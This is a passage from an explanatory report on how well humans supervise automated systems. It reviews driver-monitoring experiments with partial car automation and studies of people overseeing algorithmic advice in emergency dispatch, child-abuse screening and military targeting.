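If a drifting car would leave its lane in 4.7 seconds, a driver who takes over after 2 seconds has 2.7 seconds to correct the drift. If the car would leave its lane in 1.5 seconds, the same reaction is too slow. In a simulator study, drivers took longer to react to milder failures, and their reaction times also depended on whether they had to listen for particular letters in a stream of speech. Reaction times varied a good deal between drivers and from one failure to the next. The average can be acceptable even when many reactions are dangerously slow, and the study's statistical model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

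### The Volvo experiments

The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel for 30 minutes while the car drove itself almost perfectly round a rural test track, behind a robot-controlled car travelling at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | What happened at the obstacle |
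|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | The car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | The car did not react; 5 drivers crashed |
| 3 | 60 | 30 minutes of training, reminders to watch the road | The car did not react; 16 drivers crashed |

Eleven of the 30 drivers in the first experiment took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

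In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to prevent this. A warning appeared on the dashboard when drivers looked away for too long, and no driver in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Drivers in the third experiment received training about objects on the road that the car would not detect, including a video of the kind of situation in which they would have to brake or steer. More than a quarter of these drivers still crashed.

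*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the final seconds from video. Drivers could first see the obstacle from a crest about 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it until about 60 metres remained, or roughly three seconds at 70 km/h. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 24 metres if the car slows by 8 metres per second every second. That leaves 36 metres, or just under two seconds, to see, understand and decide. Hardly anyone braked, and most of those who avoided the obstacle steered round it.

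### Why is watching the road not enough?

All but one of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Most of those who crashed had seen the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. One said they had almost begun to steer but thought the car would go round the bag. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

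A driver who waits to see what the car will do loses most of the available time. In the first experiment, the car braked two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. If the car fails to brake at that point, the obstacle is 39 metres away and an emergency stop takes 24 metres, so a driver who has waited has 0.8 seconds to react, or slightly longer if they swerve instead. But a driver who always acted earlier would often override a car that was about to brake by itself. Greater reliability makes waiting seem more sensible, but it also makes waiting more dangerous on the rare occasion when the car does nothing.

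After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 drivers as high in trust and 26 as low. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. The ratings could be partly a rationalisation, since drivers gave them after they knew whether they had crashed. Trust also can't be the whole explanation, because the other 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

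Earlier inattention probably contributed too. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half hour, during which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. A driver who is looking at the obstacle in the final two seconds may still have started thinking about it too late.

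The 28% crash rate comes from 76 drivers, so its margin of error runs from about 19% to 39%. It also may not apply to ordinary roads. Some participants said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Driving over a rubbish bag can be more reasonable than swerving, but in the third experiment drivers hit the inflatable car as often as the bag (eight of 30 for each). Nobody faced the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiments can't show how many of the crashes the automation caused.

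### Do hands on the wheel help?

Many carmakers use sensors in the steering wheel to check that the driver is ready to take over. In the third Volvo experiment, half the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to take their hands off. The hands-on group did not start steering any earlier than the other group. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but drivers can clearly crash while holding the wheel if they expect the car to act.

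In a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, students supervising an automated car were much more likely to respond to its failure if they had to keep a hand on the wheel. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, asked 26 students to supervise the car while doing a memory task on a laptop. After one minute, the car headed for a fallen tree, leaving them about five seconds to respond. Ten of the 13 with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with two of the 13 who had to keep a hand on it. This difference is too large to attribute to chance.

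The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of driver. The Delft students were busy with another task, and a hand on the wheel may have reminded them that steering was their job. The Volvo drivers were already being reminded to watch the road, and their main problem was that they expected the car to act. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Delft researchers counted any steering or braking as a response, while in the Volvo study, steering too late counted as a crash.

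Holding the wheel may help more if a car suddenly steers the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver with hands on the wheel may resist by reflex.

### What happens when drivers expect a failure?

Drivers who know that a failure is coming do much better. In Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, 30 drivers each faced 12 silent failures in a motorway simulator and eventually took over after all 360. Each time, the automation switched off and the car began to drift very slightly. A dashboard display showed that the system was off, but no alarm sounded.

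The drivers caught every failure, including every first one, so repetition can't explain the perfect score. Repetition did make them faster. Within each set of three similar failures, the average time to take over fell from 2.21 seconds for the first to 1.57 for the third. At 70 miles an hour, that means the car travels about 20 metres less before the driver takes over.

What drivers expected is a better explanation. Volvo's drivers learned in training that the car might not detect an obstacle, whereas Louw and colleagues told theirs that the automation *would* fail, at unannounced points in the drive. Most people supervise a machine differently when they believe it will fail than when they believe it might.

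The task was also more forgiving because there was no obstacle to hit, so a slow response still counted as a success. In 50 of the 356 failures with usable data, the centre of the car crossed into another lane. If leaving the lane counts as a failed response, the success rate falls from 100% to 86%. Drivers were working on a touchscreen puzzle in 35 of those 50 cases.

Repetition seems to help most when the next failure comes soon and looks similar. In the Delft study, the car headed for a stalled motorcycle one minute after the fallen tree. Only two of the 13 hands-off students failed to respond, down from ten at the tree, although they had just two seconds. In the second Volvo experiment, by contrast, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 still hit the rubbish bag. When drivers hadn't corrected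 the drift, the car had steered back by itself, which may have reassured them that it could correct its own mistakes.

Experiments that repeat failures every few minutes therefore probably overstate how well drivers would respond to the first failure in months of ordinary driving.

### Can the car keep drivers ready to act?

In the first of two experiments published in 2026, George and colleagues compared two ways for a driver and the automation to share the steering. With shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, and the driver continuously corrects the automation. With traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, then gives up control completely and resumes steering when the driver relaxes.

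Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road at 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake. Each completed eight automated drives, four with each kind of control. In every drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it. The researchers had warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions.

Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger safety margin from a collision, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The first figure may exaggerate the benefit because the researchers defined a reaction differently in the two conditions. With shared control, it was the moment when driver and automation began to push against each other. With traded control, it was the moment when the driver gained authority over the steering. This problem does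 not affect the safety margin, where the difference was much smaller. The results do not include a count of collisions, so we cannot calculate a catch rate from them.

Drivers felt more in control on drives where they had reacted later, so a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how safely they are supervising. George and colleagues had predicted that late reactions would make drivers feel less in control. One explanation they suggest is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes people more aware of their own influence.

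The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed owners of cars with partial automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars have shared steering, where the system stays on when the driver makes small adjustments, were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and those who like to steer may choose such cars in the first place.

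The other 2026 experiment tested displays that might reveal a failure before it does harm. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) projected information onto the view ahead for 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One group saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected, another saw a green line marking its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a silent failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run through them. Each driver faced six such failures after practising on one.

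Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the results (85%). The 48 drivers should have met 288 events, so 70 are missing and the true rate could be somewhat different. Some of the drivers who took over would probably still have hit the hazard, since they acted only about 1.1 seconds ahead of it on average. Their outcomes are unknown because the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event as soon as a driver turned the wheel by ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down.

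The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by improving drivers' awareness of the situation, which was associated with more takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had intervened, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

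Showing drivers the car's planned path significantly increased their trust, but showing only the detected objects did not. The Volvo crashes suggest that higher trust could make a failure without warning more dangerous. Lighting and visibility had clearer effects than the displays. Drivers were less likely to take over at night, or when a parked vehicle or another object hid the hazard at first.

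### Should the driver supervise the car, or the car the driver?

Cabrall and colleagues also tried reversing the roles. Of the 91 students in the Delft study, 52 drove manually with automation as a backup. A camera tracked their eyes, and the automation took over when they looked away from the road for too long. In one version this was enough to trigger it, while in another the car also had to be about to leave the road or hit something. Another 13 students drove with no automation at all. (The analysis left out one student from each of these groups.)

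| Arrangement | Share of time visually distracted | Hazards with no attempt to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Driver supervises automation | 75% | 16 of 52 (31%) |
| Automation backs up driver | 54% | 3 of 102 (3%) |

The second column of results is not fully comparable because the researchers checked steering and braking records for drivers who supervised, but for drivers with a backup they relied partly on an experimenter's notes about whether the driver was trying to avoid the hazard.

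The backup also often failed to prevent collisions. Drivers crashed in 45 of those 102 encounters, while students who drove without automation had no collisions in 24 encounters. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation. Malfunctions in the prototype caused another 18. The study therefore supports the idea that people stay more alert when they are driving, but it does not show that a backup makes them safer. It also provides the manual baseline that the Volvo experiments lacked, though only for 12 students and two obstacles in a simple desktop simulator.

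### How attention changes over weeks of use

To study what happens when automation becomes routine, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have lent people camera-equipped cars for about a month. Thirty minutes on a test track is too short to show this.

In the earliest of these studies, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures, from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), replaced lower ones after the researchers found errors in how they had coded the video.

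A larger study of 29 Volvo drivers found more varied results. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, made up entirely of frequent motorway drivers using newer software, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes that study and another, in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

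Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to silence the reminder with a quick nudge of the wheel, so the drop in escalations did not mean they were more attentive. Around the time of the alerts, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

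Drivers have a harder time getting past eye-tracking cameras with a nudge of the steering wheel. *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports that a partially automated car must robustly detect when the driver's attention has wandered to earn a good rating from IIHS. This should help with the lapses in the road studies, but it would not identify a driver who watches the obstacle and waits for the car to brake, as many of those who crashed on the Volvo track did.

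### What do crash records add?

Serious crashes are so rare that automation has to be extremely reliable before a 72% catch rate is good enough. Swedish motorways have about one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 126 million kilometres that cars travel. Suppose partial automation prevented all of those crashes, but drivers missed 28% of its dangerous silent failures and every miss caused such a crash. To match the present record, the car could then have at most one dangerous silent failure every 35 million kilometres (28% of 126 million). The limit would be less strict if some missed failures did little harm, and stricter if the automation prevented only some of today's crashes.

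IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents collisions. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for years, so newer systems may do better. Crash records also contain little information about what the driver was doing. In August 2026, IIHS reported that when a driver was using a phone, police usually left it out of the crash report.

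Waymo's cars, which do not rely on a supervising driver, have a much better record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo designed its cars to handle hazards with nobody at the wheel, so this does not mean that a partially automated car would be safer without its driver. A Level 2 car still depends on a driver, who may be looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to act.

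## What happens in emergency dispatch, child protection and the use of force?

Supervisors in these settings did better when they had evidence of their own than when they had to rely on memory. Staff at an American child-abuse hotline, who heard the calls and could look up a family's records, often made sensible decisions even when the risk score was wrong. People in a simulated drone mission, who could no longer see the evidence, usually changed their minds when a robot contradicted them at random. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, by contrast, failed to act on some correct alerts.

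### Why is ignoring right advice a failure?

A supervisor can do as much harm by rejecting right advice (a false override) as by accepting wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Accepting wrong advice contributed to two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that an automated aid made an error and that the army's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

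A trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), measured how dispatchers respond to correct advice during real emergencies. It tested software that listened to calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. Recognising a cardiac arrest early matters because the dispatcher can then talk the caller through chest compressions until help arrives.

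The researchers randomly chose whether the software displayed or hid each alert. They then analysed 654 calls in which the software had identified a possible cardiac arrest and the national registry confirmed one.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

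Chance could explain all of these differences. The true effect on recognition could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but the dispatchers did so well without alerts that even obeying every alert would have added only 9.5 points.

Since the software was right in all 654 calls, every arrest that a dispatcher missed after seeing an alert was a false override. There were 22, a false override rate of 6.9%. Dispatchers who saw alerts also took just as long to recognise an arrest as colleagues who saw none, even though the software raised the alarm an average of 20 seconds before they recognised it.

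The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because about 82% of the alerts were false. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over 16 months. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. (Most of the other false alerts concerned patients who got the full response anyway.) Obeying every alert would reduce harm if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as sending a needless response. It may well be, since a patient whose heart has stopped will die without resuscitation, but that depends on how many ambulances are free for other emergencies.

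The trial can't show whether dispatchers would rely too much on the absence of an alert. The software missed 15% of all confirmed arrests, but the researchers randomised only calls that it had flagged. Dispatchers also had little reason to be reassured when no alert appeared, because they couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing, an alert was being withheld for the trial, or the software was down. It was down for a quarter of calls because the servers were too small. In ordinary use, the absence of an alert would usually mean that the software had found nothing, so dispatchers might be more inclined to trust it.

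### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

The strongest evidence in favour of human supervision comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, hotline staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on government records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. When the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a manager's approval to close the case without investigating.

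The fault caused some of the tool's inputs to wrongly appear as zero. Staff therefore saw scores that were sometimes too low or too high, though usually close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared both versions with the staff's decisions. The accident created a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves.

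The staff had paid attention to the tool. After its introduction they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This matters because people who ignore a tool avoid its errors but also gain nothing from it.

Yet their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low. An automated system acting on the displayed scores would have passed over many of these children.

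Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They noticeably resisted these only at the top of the scale. There, they declined to investigate 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls with that label, right or wrong. So they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

They could do this because they knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and could search the county's records on the family's earlier contact with child welfare services, criminal history and much else. When the fault turned a number into zero in the tool's calculation, the correct number remained in those records. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience helped, and ask whether people hired later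 would do as well.

The study's "correct" score is still only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. The results of the investigations provide some independent support for the correct scores. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. However, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that staff turned away.

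The fault also caused errors that were unusually easy to correct, because the missing facts were available elsewhere. If a record had been wrong, the tool and the person would both have relied on it. The staff apparently never discovered the fault. By considering each family's circumstances, they made better decisions than the wrong scores implied, without necessarily realising that any score was wrong. As with the heart recordings in Marburg, correcting individual outputs is a different task from noticing that a system has failed.

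Even so, this is better evidence of how people supervise at work than most laboratory studies provide, because the staff were making real decisions about children, and no researcher had planted the errors or prompted anyone to look for them.

### Random advice about whether to kill

In the drone experiments, participants had no such records to consult. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change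 their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed in those cases. Across all cases in the laboratory, this means the random advice lowered their accuracy from about 72% to about 63%.

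The reversal rate combines good and bad changes, because the robot was sometimes right to disagree. We can separate them for the laboratory experiment. Let *x* be the share of right first answers that people reversed when the robot disagreed, and *y* the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others, then

0.721*x* + 0.279*y* = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − *x*) + 0.279*y* = 0.538 (final accuracy)

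This gives *x* ≈ 53% and *y* ≈ 72%, so participants resisted about 47% of the robot's wrong contradictions and 28% of its right ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but gave in to most of both. The same calculation for the online experiment implies that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's statistical analysis, so one of the published percentages may be wrong.

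Participants' trust in the robot may have been reasonable. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but also that it was programmed to process images. In the online experiment, participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. If they believed it was right 90% of the time, deferring to it made sense. Their only real clue to its accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. The robot disagreed in about six, and two extra disagreements were too few to conclude much from.

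The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and online participants reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box and 68% when the talking humanoid did. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49.

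The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine. Holbrook and colleagues also emphasise that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. It used a memory test with flashing symbols to make people unsure about a decision that felt serious. The result is good evidence of how easily unsure people defer to a machine that sounds confident, but it provides no estimate of how often a drone crew would do so.

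### Does knowing about AI make people more careful?

Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to one that junior military personnel perform. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

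In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but chose at random whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. After advice from the AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They argue that complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

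The curve is real but shallow, and its right-hand end is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The curve shows who was most open to advice, but we would need separate figures for right and wrong advice to know who used it best.

Many participants also had little reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

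### Can civilians stand in for soldiers?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect soldiers to perform this identification task differently than their survey respondents had. In May 2025, they and Resnick Samotin tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

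The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a visual guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Among rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description hardly affected civilians.

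Military training is only one possible explanation for the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. That conclusion is doubtful. The analysis was supposed to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it covers 1,592 rounds for the civilians. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in 45% of them, so we would expect about 1,580 rounds with advice in total, whether or not the AI agreed with the participant. The analysis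 therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a participant's right answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. The rates for wrong advice also seem to include rounds in which the AI repeated the participant's own mistake, so they can't be turned into catch rates.

In an Australian experiment, AI labels made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot when the cadets could see the target themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets control a simulated remote gun while watching 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the cadets could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those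 that object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The wrong labels did not detectably mislead the cadets, but the correct ones did not detectably help them either. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The largest military study suggests distrust of the AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets in real operations, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely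 to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But a lower approval rate shows only that they were warier of the AI, not that they could tell which of its recommendations were wrong.

Soldiers may also behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. A passage of the paper, quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security, describes reports from Gaza that many operators approved targets suggested by an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before any operator saw a target.

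Soldiers take a machine's advice on questions that have no factual answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their judgement, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Neither choice was an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people catch errors, but it suggests that a robot can sway a moral judgement about as much as a person can.

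Together, the military experiments suggest that civilians are a poor substitute for soldiers who know the task and can see the target. Civilians may be a better substitute when nobody can check the machine's claim, because training in aircraft recognition does not help someone remember a symbol that has vanished. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing military and police personnel on more realistic tasks. Three of the four military studies used cadets, who had not yet had to make such decisions in war.

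### What could each supervisor check?

The four main studies differ in how much evidence the supervisor had apart from the AI's output.

| Task | Evidence the supervisor could use | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline reports | The call and the family's records | Decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one |
| Emergency calls | The same conversation that the software heard, and further questions to the caller | Dispatchers missed 6.9% of arrests despite a right alert |
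| Aircraft identification | A partly hidden image and a guide to its features | Reliance on AI peaked among people who knew a little about it |
| Drone targets | Memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | Participants reversed most answers when the robot disagreed |

The hotline staff had the best evidence because much of it did not come through the tool. The dispatchers could question the caller further, but that used up the 20 seconds the alert could have saved. In an emergency, a supervisor can lose the benefit of correct advice by taking time to check it.

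This comparison can't isolate the effect of evidence, because the studies also differ in their participants, stakes and kinds of advice. Differences within a single study are more informative. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, one of the three features could be completely hidden. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds than in the easier ones, adjusting for other factors. The harder rounds always came second, so tiredness may have contributed, but the increase is what we would expect if people rely more on advice they can't check.

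An officer who approves air strikes may have less direct evidence than the Australian cadets, who could see whether a stranger held a rifle or a camera. The case for a strike may rest on a large body of intelligence that the AI has already sifted, and checking it takes time. Shereshevsky illustrates the change of scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. One officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

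## Why do supervisors miss errors?

The best-supported explanation is that supervisors often can't work out the right answer themselves, so they can judge only whether the AI's answer looks plausible. Researchers have also blamed anchoring on the AI's answer, fading attention, the rarity of errors, the AI's steady reliability and loss of skill. The evidence for these explanations is mixed, or comes mostly from studies of radar screens, cockpits and control rooms that predate modern AI. Under each explanation, misses should become more common in different conditions, so researchers can test the explanations separately.

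| Possible cause | What should make misses more common | Evidence from people supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| No independent check | Less evidence apart from the AI's output | Strong, from several fields |
| Anchoring | Seeing the AI's answer before forming one's own | Mixed |
| Fading attention | More time on watch | Some from driving, little from medicine |
| Rare errors | A lower error rate | Suggestive, from a letter-search task |
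| Steady reliability | Unchanging performance while the supervisor has other work | Little; the main experiments simulated a cockpit |
| Loss of skill | Months of working with the AI | Conflicting, from colonoscopy |

### No independent check

A doctor who can work out the right dose can compare it with the AI's. Otherwise, the doctor must judge whether a sensible colleague might give the AI's dose, a check that will catch a twelvefold overdose but not a plausible mistake.

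Deferring may even be rational. Take the earlier two-answer example, in which the doctor is right in a share *a* of cases and the AI in a share *r*, with independent errors. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the AI is

*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

If the doctor is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI is right in 75% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that figure rises to 97%. A doctor with no further evidence would make the fewest mistakes by always deferring to the AI, but would then catch none of its errors. The same is true whenever an AI is more accurate than its supervisors, who can improve on it only if something about a particular case shows that it is wrong.

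The most informative experiments test the same people on errors that are easy to check and errors that are hard to check. In both mammograms and discharge papers, doctors caught the easy errors at about three times the rate of the hard ones. General inattention or blind trust in machines should have affected both kinds of error about equally.

Doctors' confidence also suggests that many of them examine the X-ray but can't tell whether the AI is right. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors felt less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice. Had they accepted it without examining the X-ray, they would presumably have felt as sure as usual. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found lower confidence after wrong AI advice in two studies and no such drop in a third. It also reports that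 experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow wrong advice. This fits the explanation, because experts usually have a better basis for checking an answer.

Sometimes supervisors can check the advice, but doing so takes extra work. In one X-ray that Gaube and colleagues used, overlapping ribs could look like a nodule. Doctors could have used the viewer's contrast and magnification tools to find the right diagnosis, but many got it wrong, even when the advice was accurate.

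### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means that people's judgements tend to shift towards the first answer they see. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a doctor who has seen a diagnosis may look for features that fit it. They note that doctors usually review a case themselves before consulting a colleague, whereas software may show its answer before the doctor has looked at the case.

To isolate anchoring, researchers can vary whether people see the AI's advice before or after judging the case themselves, while keeping the case and the advice the same. If people defer only because they can't check the answer, the order should make little difference, but if they anchor, they should defer more when they see the advice first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred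 more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement. A language model's explanations produced particularly strong deference among physicians when shown first.

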